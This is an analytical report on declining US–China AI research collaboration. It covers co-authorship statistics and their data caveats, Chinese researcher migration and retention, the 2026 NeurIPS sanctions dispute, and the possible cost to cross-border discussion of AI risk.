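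Okamura suggests that a fall in the number of Chinese researchers in 2008 and 2009 may have caused the dip in output. Changes in database coverage could also have contributed. Either way, the figures for the early 2010s probably make the partnership's strengthening look faster, and its reversal after 2019 more abrupt, than they were.

Gallo and colleagues, who also used OpenAlex, place the start of the divergence in AI much earlier, in the 2000s. Their results and Okamura's conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Okamura compared joint papers with each country's total output, most of which was domestic, so closeness could rise just because both countries were doing more international research. Gallo and colleagues used the benchmark described earlier, which depends only on international activity, and found that joint AI papers and citations fell increasingly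 short of it.

The shortfall was measured in standard deviations, so it can grow just because there are more papers, even if the percentage shortfall stays the same. But the divergence looked even stronger after correction for the variance in the simulated networks.

Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research, not only the United States and China, were diverging from one another. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, Canada and Japan strengthened their ties with both. India, South Korea and Singapore moved towards China and away from the United States. Large research communities may need foreign partners less. This would also help explain the citation results, since visa rules and grant conditions do not stop Americans from citing Chinese papers.

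Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), using more recent data, place the decisive change later. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and describe 2017–2021 as the period of peak collaboration, already under political strain, and 2022–2025 as one of "strategic bifurcation". These are broad phases for the whole international network, so they don't date the US–China peak precisely.

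### Leading conferences

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent conference figures, covering 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. In computer vision, 40% of papers from 2020 onwards had authors in more than one country, the highest share yet. The international share fell sharply in machine learning, as measured by papers from NeurIPS and two similar conferences.

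The researchers suspect that worsening US–China relations contributed to the fall. Collaboration between the two countries made up about 12.4% of international collaboration across all the conferences, more than for any other pair, but only about 8% in machine learning.

The 8% figure is weak evidence of a decline because it covers only 2020–2024, and a low level in one period doesn't show that the level used to be higher. The AI Index's 2.1% increase in joint papers is also cited as support, but it shows slow growth rather than a fall.

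The fall in machine learning could also be partly an artefact of the data. Li, Jin and colleagues found papers through their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that many publishers assign, and took the authors' details from OpenAlex. Machine learning conferences often publish papers without DOIs, so the sample may not be typical of the field. If OpenAlex also lacked some of the authors' addresses, international papers could look domestic.

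They also measured the share of all pairs of co-authors who worked in different countries. In machine learning it was only 5% in 2020–2024. In most subfields the share had peaked in 2010–2014, before any of the American measures. But larger teams automatically reduce this share. If one of two authors works abroad, the only pair is international, but if one of six does, only five of the 15 pairs are. Papers at the general AI conferences averaged 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024, so some of the fall probably reflects team size.

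China meanwhile overtook every other region in contributions to NeurIPS, according to an analysis by Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) of all the papers the conference accepted in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). These figures do not show how many papers were joint, but they suggest that Chinese groups no longer need American co-authors to get into the field's leading conference.

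In late March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, The Wire China reported, and the announcement caused an uproar among AI researchers. A rule like this would lower the number of joint papers at NeurIPS even if the researchers kept working together and published elsewhere.

| Source | Papers studied | Period | Finding |
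|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI publications | 2010–2021 | Joint papers up about fourfold, but only 2.1% in the last year |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | AI publications | 2020–2021 | Joint papers up about 3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Leading AI journals and conferences | 1990–2021 | Joint share of American papers rising; joint share of Chinese papers down slightly from 2017 |
| Gallo and colleagues | AI papers in OpenAlex | 2000–2021 | Joint papers and citations up, but increasingly below prediction |
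| Li, Jin and colleagues | 13 leading AI conferences | 2000–2024 | International share in machine learning down sharply in 2020–2024 |
| Okamura | 15 scientific fields, including AI | Two decades to 2021 | Closeness falling from about 2019 in most fields |
| ASPI | 74 critical technologies | 2005–2024 | Joint work peaked in 2019; size-adjusted measure drifting back to its 2005 level |

### What the figures miss

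Researchers do not agree on which papers are about AI. The journal study mentioned earlier found roughly 14,000 joint papers in three decades, while the AI Index, which included other kinds of publication, counted more than 19,000 in 2020 and 2021. *International collaboration on AI articles, by selected country*, from the US government statistics agency NCSES, starts with the subject codes of the Scopus database and uses an algorithm to find further AI papers. Zhou and colleagues chose a list of journals and conferences instead, so they would miss an AI paper in a medical journal.

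The AI Index changed its definition and data sources between its 2023 and 2024 editions, so figures from the two do not form a single series. Comparing figures from different sources is even riskier. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers in their sample had international authors in 2020. A report on the first quarter of 2026 put the figure at 29.9%, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). These two figures describe different sets of papers, so the gap probably does not reflect a collapse in international collaboration.

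Databases that cover mainly journals miss much of AI research. About half of the papers Zhou and colleagues studied came from conferences, and some influential work appears only as preprints, which authors post online without peer review. OpenAlex includes all three types, but many of its records lack the authors' countries, so Okamura excluded roughly 30% to 80% of papers, depending on the field. Okamura assumed that the excluded papers followed the same trends as the rest.

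Joint papers can also disappear from the data when an author with posts in both countries stops listing the Chinese one, even if the same people are still doing the same work. After the disclosure cases, researchers had good reason to be careful about listing Chinese posts. Across all fields, the number of authors listing both an American and a Chinese affiliation fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for *Nature* cited by Scientific American.

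Some of these researchers must have given up one of their posts, which would be a real loss of contact, but others may have kept both posts and stopped listing one on their papers. Both changes look the same in publication data, so the fall in joint papers somewhat overstates the loss of working relationships.

Company laboratories cause a similar problem. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took affiliations from the text of conference papers and found that Microsoft Research Asia had 612 papers, more than any other company laboratory. As with ResNet, these papers count as Chinese by address but American by Microsoft's headquarters. Alibaba overtook the laboratory in yearly collaborations with universities in 2019, so counts based on headquarters would show a decline in American involvement that counts based on addresses would not show.

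Companies also publish less about their most advanced models than they used to. OpenAI, for example, withheld the design and training details of GPT-4 in 2023. If a company stops publishing for commercial reasons, which may have nothing to do with China, any joint papers it would have written are missing from the data. This also makes exchanges between company researchers, which were always hard to measure, even harder to track.

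### Chinese policies and Chinese growth

Chinese researchers might have written fewer papers with Americans even without pressure from the United States. Min and colleagues estimated that by 2018 Chinese AI research no longer lagged behind American research in its choice of topics. Chinese doctoral students who once needed an American partner to work on the newest problems could increasingly find partners in China.

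In early 2020 the Chinese government also told universities and research institutes to stop relying on counts of papers in international journals when they hired, promoted and paid researchers. It banned cash bonuses for such papers and encouraged publication in Chinese journals. These changes made American co-authors who could help with English and foreign editors less valuable.

The reform probably mattered less in AI than in chemistry or medicine, because AI researchers compete mainly for places at international conferences. It did not stop Chinese researchers from publishing, since China's share of the world's AI papers rose strongly after 2020.

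China's data laws are another possible cause. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which both took effect in late 2021, made it harder to send some kinds of data abroad. They could delay a joint project on hospital scans or driving records, though not one that uses a public collection of images. In 2024 the government created an exemption for data from academic cooperation, provided it contained no personal or "important" information. Chinese officials define what counts as important.

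Neither Chinese policy can have started the decline in closeness, because both came after 2019, though they may have slowed a later recovery. A general turn inward by China should also have weakened its ties with Europe and Japan, but Kitajima and Okamura found that it continued to grow closer to both up to 2021. Research Professional News' *US-China research collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019* also reports that joint papers between China and the European Union kept increasing.

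Growth in Chinese research is a better explanation, at least for the slow divergence in AI that began in the 2000s. It explains why China's share of joint papers fell while the American share rose, and why other large producers also drifted apart. It explains the turn in 2019 less well, because that turn affected only the United States and China, even though China was outgrowing its other partners too. American policy and the distrust that came with it are a more likely cause.

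### Did AI decouple earlier, later or less than other fields?

US–Chinese research decoupled later in AI than in other fields, measured by the number of joint papers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that joint papers across all fields peaked in 2019, while other counts put the peak a year or two earlier. In AI, the number was still rising slowly in 2021. AI had also decoupled less by then, since growth in its joint papers had only slowed, while the number in other fields was already falling.

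AI looks like an early case of decoupling if the term means that the two countries collaborate less than their international activity would predict. They were falling behind that benchmark long before the China Initiative, while the number of joint papers was still growing quickly. This gradual loss of relative importance is a weaker form of decoupling than the fall in joint papers elsewhere, because it did not require anyone to break off contact.

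AI had probably joined the decline in US–China co-authorship by 2024. Simon and Wagner, whose data run to that year, list AI among the fields where joint work fell most sharply, and Zhang and colleagues describe the years after 2021 as a split. The Emerging Technology Observatory's finding that AI was resisting the trend was reasonable for 2021 but is now out of date. The size of the drop is uncertain because most of the consistent yearly series end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the American export controls on advanced chips, both in late 2022, made AI more central to the rivalry.

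## Did Chinese AI researchers leave the United States or stop coming?

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. But a growing share of China's best young researchers now work in China, and many of them have probably never lived in the United States. This matters for joint research because many US–China collaborations began in American graduate schools.

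The number of Chinese researchers in the United States can fall because established scientists leave, because new graduates go home, or because students never come. The evidence for each is different, but press reports often treat them as one "brain drain".

### Departures before and after 2018

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) used the affiliations listed on papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who had moved from the United States to China. They counted a scientist as having left if the scientist's first paper listed an American affiliation and a later one listed a Chinese affiliation and no American one.

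| Scientists leaving the US for China | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 138 | 196 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 239 | 416 | 639 |
| Life science | 131 | 280 | 393 | 478 |
| Social sciences and others | 13 | 34 | 57 | 75 |
| Total | 370 | 691 | 1,062 | 1,490 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that departures, which were already rising steadily, rose faster after 2018. The annual number grew by about 87 a year before 2018 and 143 a year afterwards, but percentage growth slowed slightly, from about 14% a year to 12%. The case for an overall effect therefore depends on whether departures would otherwise have grown by a fixed number or a fixed percentage each year.

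Departures in engineering and computer science, which include AI, rose faster than the earlier trend, whether it is projected as a percentage or a straight line. In 2021, 298 people left. About 278 would have left if departures had kept growing at the earlier percentage rate, and about 241 if they had grown by the same number each year. The excess was therefore about 20 to 57 people, in a field far larger than AI.

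These counts also don't account for the size of the Chinese scientific workforce in the United States. That workforce may have grown too, in which case more people would leave each year even if each person were no more likely to go. Xie and colleagues describe returnees as very few relative to that workforce. Their method also misses people who published in China before starting an American doctorate. Papers appear months or years after a move, so some of the departures dated to 2019 must have happened before the China Initiative began.

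The team also counted departures separately for junior scientists, who left within a few years of their first paper, and experienced ones, who had published at least 25. By 2018, yearly departures were already four to five times their 2005–2010 average among junior scientists and three to four times among experienced ones. The increase began well before the China Initiative, so something else was drawing scientists back to China.

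### How many wanted to leave?

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending. They found that 61% had thought about leaving the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those who wanted to avoid applying feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, as one would expect after the disclosure cases.

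The most quoted result is that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, but that figure combines the 51% who felt unsafe with the 21% who were unsure. Those who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence nearly as often as government investigations, so the initiative was only part of the reason. 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The survey cannot show how common these feelings were among all Chinese-origin faculty. The Asian American Scholar Forum, founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey by asking its members and 11 professional associations to pass on a link. Nobody knows how many people received the link, and people affected by the initiative had more reason to respond. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose and may have given answers that suited it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the harm.

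A smaller survey at five universities, used as a check on the larger one, had a response rate of 32%. It found a similar level of fear, with 59% of respondents feeling unsafe, but only 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with nearly half in the larger survey. The figures for fear therefore look more reliable than those for thinking about leaving.

People who seriously think about leaving may never do so, and may not choose China if they do. About as many respondents had considered countries outside Asia as countries within it. The sample also underrepresented young people, with 30% aged 40 or younger, compared with 63% in a Census Bureau survey. Because junior faculty were more likely than full professors to have considered leaving, this would have made the overall figure too low, partly offsetting the other biases.

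Engineers and computer scientists were more afraid to do research than mathematicians and physical scientists, and more likely to want to avoid federal grants. But they were no more likely to have considered leaving the country. Perhaps they thought they could do without grants by joining an American company, an option fewer mathematicians have.

### The AI researchers of 2019

In July 2019, before the measures had much effect, MacroPolo estimated that the NeurIPS conference had accepted work by about 2,800 Chinese researchers over the previous decade. Roughly 1,700 of them, or 60%, were in the United States.

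*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 authors in the think tank's NeurIPS 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were in other countries.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had moved from universities into industry, and more than half of those at companies worked for seven of the largest American technology firms. These moves could have reduced joint research with China even without anyone leaving the country, since companies may restrict what their staff publish and with whom.

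This is good evidence against a mass departure of leading AI researchers. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even 79% would be a large majority. It is weaker evidence that the measures had no effect on departures. Sheehan and Zhuang put the historical long-term stay rate at around 90%, but they had no comparable group from an earlier, calmer six-year period. The sample also includes only researchers successful enough to publish at NeurIPS, who could find good jobs in either country.

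Evidence on new graduates is older. CSET found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, but its data ended in 2018, before most of the measures. Xie and colleagues cite a similar figure for science and engineering as a whole, 87% for 2005–2015, but it comes from a survey that asked graduates whether they intended to stay.

Researchers could not have calculated a five-year stay rate for the class of 2021 until 2026. The best sign of an earlier change is the small drop Flynn and colleagues found in first jobs taken in the United States, but their data cover all the sciences and end in 2019. Recent AI graduates may therefore have begun to return to China in larger numbers while their professors have stayed.

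### Where the next generation works

People who never came to America are hard to count because they leave no American record. The closest measure is the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, published this figure in September 2026 as part of a new edition of MacroPolo's tracker. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, had covered the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

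The tracker treats the country where someone earned their first degree as their country of origin. The new edition covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Ma and Yang collected the data with AI tools, which allowed a much larger sample than before.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
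| All authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |

Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different workplace shares for 2022, 42% for the United States and 28% for China, but find the same trend. A separate count by The Economist, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

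The 69% includes people who studied in the United States and returned to China, as well as people who never left. If people return as rarely as the 2019 authors did, returns are too rare to explain such a large increase, and most of it must come from people who stayed in China. But recent graduates may behave differently, and the published shares don't separate returnees from people who never left.

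Counts of NeurIPS authors may also miss some Chinese researchers in America. Leading American AI companies now publish less, so a researcher who joins one may stop appearing in the counts while still living in the United States. Chinese companies, meanwhile, have published much of their best work. This difference would make America's share of authors fall faster than its share of researchers.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

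In October 2026, The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The figure, which comes from Ma and Yang's data, is easy to misunderstand.

In 2025, for every author with a first degree from the United States who worked in China, 30 authors with a first degree from China worked in the United States. This ratio does not count moves made that year, so someone who came from Beijing in 1998 counts the same as someone who arrived in 2024.

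The ratio also doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers returned to China. Yang Zhilin earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then went back to China and founded the AI company Moonshot. The ratio would exclude him because his undergraduate degree and his job are both in China. A Chinese citizen who earned an undergraduate degree at Berkeley and then returned would count as an American working in China.

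Some press summaries treated the ratio as a rate of migration. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, described the "one" in the ratio as a researcher who had moved from the United States to China. That reading would imply that hardly any Chinese researchers go home, which the data cannot show.

The ratio fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025, but chance could account for a good part of the change, so it is weak evidence that China was becoming more attractive to Americans. The published shares imply that the 2025 sample contained at most about 60 people with American first degrees working in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller, and its figure must have depended on a handful of people.

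The same caution applies to the Carnegie report's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and "net loss" of 1,729 for China. Each figure is close to the number of sampled authors working in the country minus the number educated there. The figures cover decades of migration, much of it from before 2018.

### How retention can stay high while arrivals fall

The number of Chinese researchers in the United States next year, $S_{t+1}$, depends on this year's number, $S_t$, the share who leave, $d$, and the number who arrive, $a_t$:

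$$S_{t+1} = (1-d)\,S_t + a_t$$

Suppose that 1,000 Chinese AI researchers work in America and 2% leave each year, close to the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. If 100 arrive in a year, the total grows to 1,080. If only 50 arrive, it still grows, to 1,030. The total would shrink only if fewer than 20 arrived. Retention among the original 1,000 would be equally high in each case, so a study that followed only them would not detect the drop in arrivals.

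America's Chinese-educated workforce can therefore keep growing for years after the country becomes less attractive to students. Many researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2025 chose their graduate school around 2020 or earlier. Their careers would hardly reflect the visa restrictions and research cuts of 2025 yet, as IANS also noted.

China has also become a larger source of AI researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites MacroPolo's finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Ma and Yang found that the Chinese-educated share of America's researchers rose another four percentage points by 2025, even as a larger share of Chinese graduates worked in China.

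The United States was getting a smaller share of top researchers from China, but probably more of them in total, because China was producing so many more. The share of NeurIPS authors who had a first degree from China but worked elsewhere fell only from about 20% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, and the conference had more than six times as many authors in 2025 as in 2018.

### DeepSeek's authors

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors and officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in the Hoover Institution study *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the 223 people named on the company's first five papers and found affiliations for 201 of them. More than half, 111, had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point.

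Thirty-one of those 49 researchers had spent just one year in the United States, and only nine had stayed for five years or more. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities train researchers like these for careers in China because the United States does not retain them.

That conclusion does not follow from the sample, which includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers. A Chinese graduate who stayed in America to work for Google would not be in it, so it cannot be used to estimate how many stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and then looked at where they went, which is the right approach for this question.

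Some of the affiliations are also probably wrong. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, which can confuse people who share a name, especially a common Chinese name. Several DeepSeek authors, for example, are listed as currently working at American hospitals or drug companies. Some of the one-year stays could also come from a paper by someone else with the same name.

The study does show that a company can build a leading model mostly with people trained in China, as DeepSeek did. The finding held when the Hoover Institution extended the work to seven papers in June 2026. Those papers had 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, while 80 (about 30%) had some American experience, up from 24% a year earlier. Those 80 were also the most cited group.

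The update also reports that how long someone had stayed in America did not predict whether they returned. Only 13 people had stayed for five years or more, so even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected.

### Fear, pay and better jobs

Well-publicized returns to China are a poor guide to why researchers move. When Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would go back to China, an article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending him home. But he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a post that would attract many professors regardless of the initiative. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists people from several fields, including a Nobel laureate. Such a list can't show whether departures are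 rising or falling, because it leaves out everyone who stayed and everyone who moved the other way.

Fear clearly affected whether some people planned to stay. In Xie and colleagues' survey, those who felt unsafe or unwelcome were considerably more likely to have considered leaving, even after adjustment for field, rank and region. In Lee and Li's earlier survey, 42% of the scientists of Chinese descent said the investigations or the initiative had affected their plans to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese researchers described customs officers confiscating and searching electronic devices, and that long visa delays left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees.

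Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot show that fear made researchers want to leave, because people already unhappy in an American department may be more likely to report both fear and a wish to leave. Few AI researchers left, even though officials often named their field as sensitive, which suggests that fear was not the main reason for departures.

China's attractions better explain the timing of departures, which were rising steadily long before 2018. Xie and colleagues list growing research budgets, high social prestige, good pay, and capable collaborators and assistants. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China had few places to do leading AI research. Now researchers can work on advanced models there in their own language. Of the ten researchers in their sample who returned to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms,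 and five became professors at top universities.

Pay no longer gives America much of an advantage, according to Ma, who told The News International (*China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026) that compensation at Chinese AI companies was "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. That may be true of the best-known firms, but he gave no figures. Family considerations, such as ageing parents or a spouse's career, must also decide many cases, but none of these studies measured how often.

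Where Chinese students go instead of America suggests why they avoid it. Those who are afraid to come or cannot get a visa can still go to Britain or Singapore, while those who want a job at DeepSeek will stay in China. Up to 2019, the students in Flynn and colleagues' data who avoided America mostly chose other English-speaking countries, which points to American hostility as the reason. Since 2022, however, the share of leading Chinese AI researchers working outside China has fallen from 43% to 31%. Better opportunities at home explain that fall more naturally, though the two results cover different groups as well as different years.

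Ma and Yang think China's job market and American visa restrictions are both likely causes of the recent change, but they did not test how much each contributed. Their data might allow a rough test because it includes where authors took their first degrees. If Proclamation 10043 were a major cause, the share of graduates working in America should have fallen much more for Beihang and other universities with military ties than for similar universities without them. If Chinese jobs were the main cause, the share should have changed by about the same amount for both groups.

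Without that comparison, the most plausible reading is that a small number of established AI researchers left the United States out of fear, while a much larger number of young ones stayed in China because of its AI industry. American visa policy probably also kept some young researchers from coming, but how many is unknown.

The Chinese government has also begun to restrict movement. Since 15 September 2026 it has been able to stop people who violate its export controls from leaving the country, The News International reported. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expected students and mid-career engineers to find it harder to cross borders than founders and elite researchers, who may still have the connections and money to do so. Li said that the "tacit layer", meaning researchers' unwritten know-how,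 stops moving.

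## What did the weaker ties cost discussion of AI risk?

Researchers' unwritten knowledge includes their sense of what could go wrong with the systems they build. If American and Chinese scientists see less of each other, they have fewer chances to compare notes on those dangers. The argument that this has made AI less safe has five steps:

1. Scientific ties between the United States and China weakened.
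2. Those ties connected people who were able to discuss AI risk.
3. These people would have discussed it if the ties had held.
4. Their discussions would have made a difference to safety.
5. Nothing else replaced the discussions.

There is good evidence that ties weakened, although joint work probably declined later in AI than in other fields, and American policy was only one cause. The other four steps are less certain. Someone who gave each one an independent 70% chance should give all four together only about 24%. But a step can also be partly true, so the question at each one is how much was lost.

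### How many joint safety papers could have been lost?

China remained American safety researchers' largest foreign partner throughout the China Initiative, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Published totals allow a rough estimate of how many papers researchers in the two countries wrote together, which the ranking doesn't show.

The Emerging Technology Observatory counted 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese author from 2019 to 2024. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. The number of joint US–Chinese safety papers can be estimated in two ways. One is to take 2% of the joint AI paper counts from The National and Stanford HAI. The other is to start from the safety articles and assume that they were as likely to be joint as AI journal articles in general, at 14.0% of American papers and 11.8% of Chinese ones.

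| Starting figure | Calculation | Joint safety papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade | 2% of 4,600 a year | 92 |
| 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021 | 2% | 193 |
| 6,772 Chinese safety articles in six years | 11.8% of 1,129 a year | 133 |
| 11,829 American safety articles in six years | 14.0% of 1,972 a year | 276 |

The last two rows describe the same joint papers and should match, so the twofold gap between them gives an idea of the error. The true number was probably between 90 and 280 a year.

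To get from there to the number lost, let $J$ be the joint safety papers that researchers published each year and $l$ the share that weaker ties prevented:

$$\text{papers lost a year} = J \times \frac{l}{1-l}$$

Dividing by $1-l$ is necessary because $J$ includes only the papers that researchers wrote. If they lost 20% of the papers they would otherwise have written, the 190 published papers are 80% of about 238, and about 48 are missing.

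| Case | Joint safety papers a year | Share lost | Lost a year | Lost in 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92 | 10% | 10 | about 60 |
| Middle | 190 | 20% | 48 | about 285 |
| High | 276 | one third | 138 | about 830 |

The 20% figure is the fall in joint papers across all fields between 2017 and 2024. Using it for every year from 2019 probably overstates the early losses, and the low case allows for that. Tech Monitor reported that joint AI papers fell by 6% in 2021, while the AI Index's revised figures showed a slight rise. The high case includes papers that further growth would have added. All three cases include losses caused by Chinese policy and the pandemic.

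In the middle case, the missing joint papers equal less than 2% of all safety articles with an American or Chinese author. Most of the research probably went ahead anyway, because scientists who lost partners in the other country kept publishing at nearly the same rate. Many of the joint papers presumably became papers by authors in one country, so the calculation is a better measure of lost contact than of lost findings.

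The Emerging Technology Observatory also defines AI safety very broadly, including topics such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The model that sorts the articles sometimes misclassifies them. The American share of safety articles was 40% in the Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, but 30% in the edition covering 2018 to 2023. Five of the six years overlap, so much of that difference probably comes from changes in the data.

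Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published a narrower count in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The count covered papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors on the safety of large models and of AI systems for scientific research. Concordia AI found nearly 15 a month in the six months to May 2024, or about 180 a year. That is at most one in six of the Chinese safety articles in the broader count. If the same proportion holds for joint papers, the middle case implies a loss of at most about eight joint papers a year on the risks of the most advanced systems.

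### Would scientists have discussed the risks?

Eight papers a year is a small number, but researchers also talk to people they don't write papers with. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (2026) found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS (2.7%) had authors in both countries. The article also quotes a conference spokeswoman, who said that students and their advisers often keep working together long after the student has left.

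However, most of these people were not discussing AI risk when the ties began to weaken. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in the subject to a few scientists in the late 2010s. None of the three AI researchers charged under the China Initiative seems to have worked mainly on safety. As late as mid-2023, more than a year after the initiative ended, Concordia AI was finding only about six Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models.

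Chinese research on these risks then grew quickly, when ties with Americans were already weaker, so Chinese scientists evidently did not need close contact to take an interest. The release of ChatGPT and of Chinese companies' own large models probably did more to interest them, because it gave them powerful systems to worry about and experiment on.

Concordia AI identified 11 groups that had produced a substantial part of this research, and some of them had American connections. One was at Microsoft Research Asia, and another belonged to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Company laboratories like these can keep Chinese and American scientists in contact even when their universities publish no papers together.

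The weaker ties may also harm discussion of AI risk later. A Chinese student who started an American doctorate in 2019 could now be running a research group and have former classmates at American AI companies. A student who stayed in Beijing would not have formed those friendships. But Flynn and colleagues found that many of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries. Canada and Britain both have strong AI safety research, so a student who chose Montreal or Oxford may have had the same conversations about AI risk there.

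The flow of Americans to China has shrunk much more. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that about 11,000 American students were in China in 2019 and fewer than 2,000 are there now, most of them on short undergraduate programmes. China's long border closure must account for part of the fall. Few young Americans are now getting to know Chinese researchers in Chinese laboratories.

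Fear could have reduced discussion of risk more than ordinary joint work. Many scientists of Chinese descent in Lee and Li's survey had cut back communication with their collaborators in China. A nervous scientist would expect a conversation about how to stop an AI model from helping someone make a pathogen, or how a model might evade monitoring, to look more suspicious than one about image recognition. This effect is plausible, but the survey did not cover AI risk.

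### Conferences and professional bodies

Scientists also meet through organisations that neither government runs. American technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study the effects of AI on society. Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018, about two weeks before Sessions announced the China Initiative, and left in 2020. Baidu may have left because relations between the two countries were poor by then, but it may also have decided that membership was not worth the fee.

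After the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE, a large professional association for engineers, told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. Chinese scientists protested. Within days the department clarified what its rules allowed, and the IEEE lifted the limits.

The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026 repeated the episode on a larger scale. NeurIPS (2026) said the handbook it released on 23 March linked to a government sanctions search tool that covers many more restrictions than the conference has to follow. Caixin Global (2026) named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the Chinese companies affected.

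Two days later the China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. On 27 March the government-backed China Association for Science and Technology stopped taking funding applications from scholars who wanted to attend. It would redirect the money to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights, according to its *Statement* (2026). It also withdrew recognition of papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026.

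The Wire China reported that the organisers apologised and reversed the policy four days after it came to light. The rule now applies only to "Specially Designated Nationals", people and organisations whose assets the US Treasury has frozen. NeurIPS still counts peer review, editing and publishing as services it may not provide to them, according to its *Institutional Eligibility* page. That may be stricter than necessary. Caixin Global notes that the Treasury's sanctions office said in 2004 that ordinary peer review was allowed, though rewriting a paper with a sanctioned party might not be.

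In both the IEEE and NeurIPS cases, an American organisation read a security rule too broadly, and the rule turned out to allow some participation by Chinese scientists. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the original NeurIPS wording would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Cautious lawyers can do this kind of damage without new government action.

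Correcting the mistake did not undo all of its effects. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the review of papers, and Nan Jiang, a professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020. NeurIPS (2026) opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Researchers who cannot get an American visa can still go to Sydney or Paris, so attendance there will be a fairly good measure of how many Chinese scientists stay away because of the dispute.

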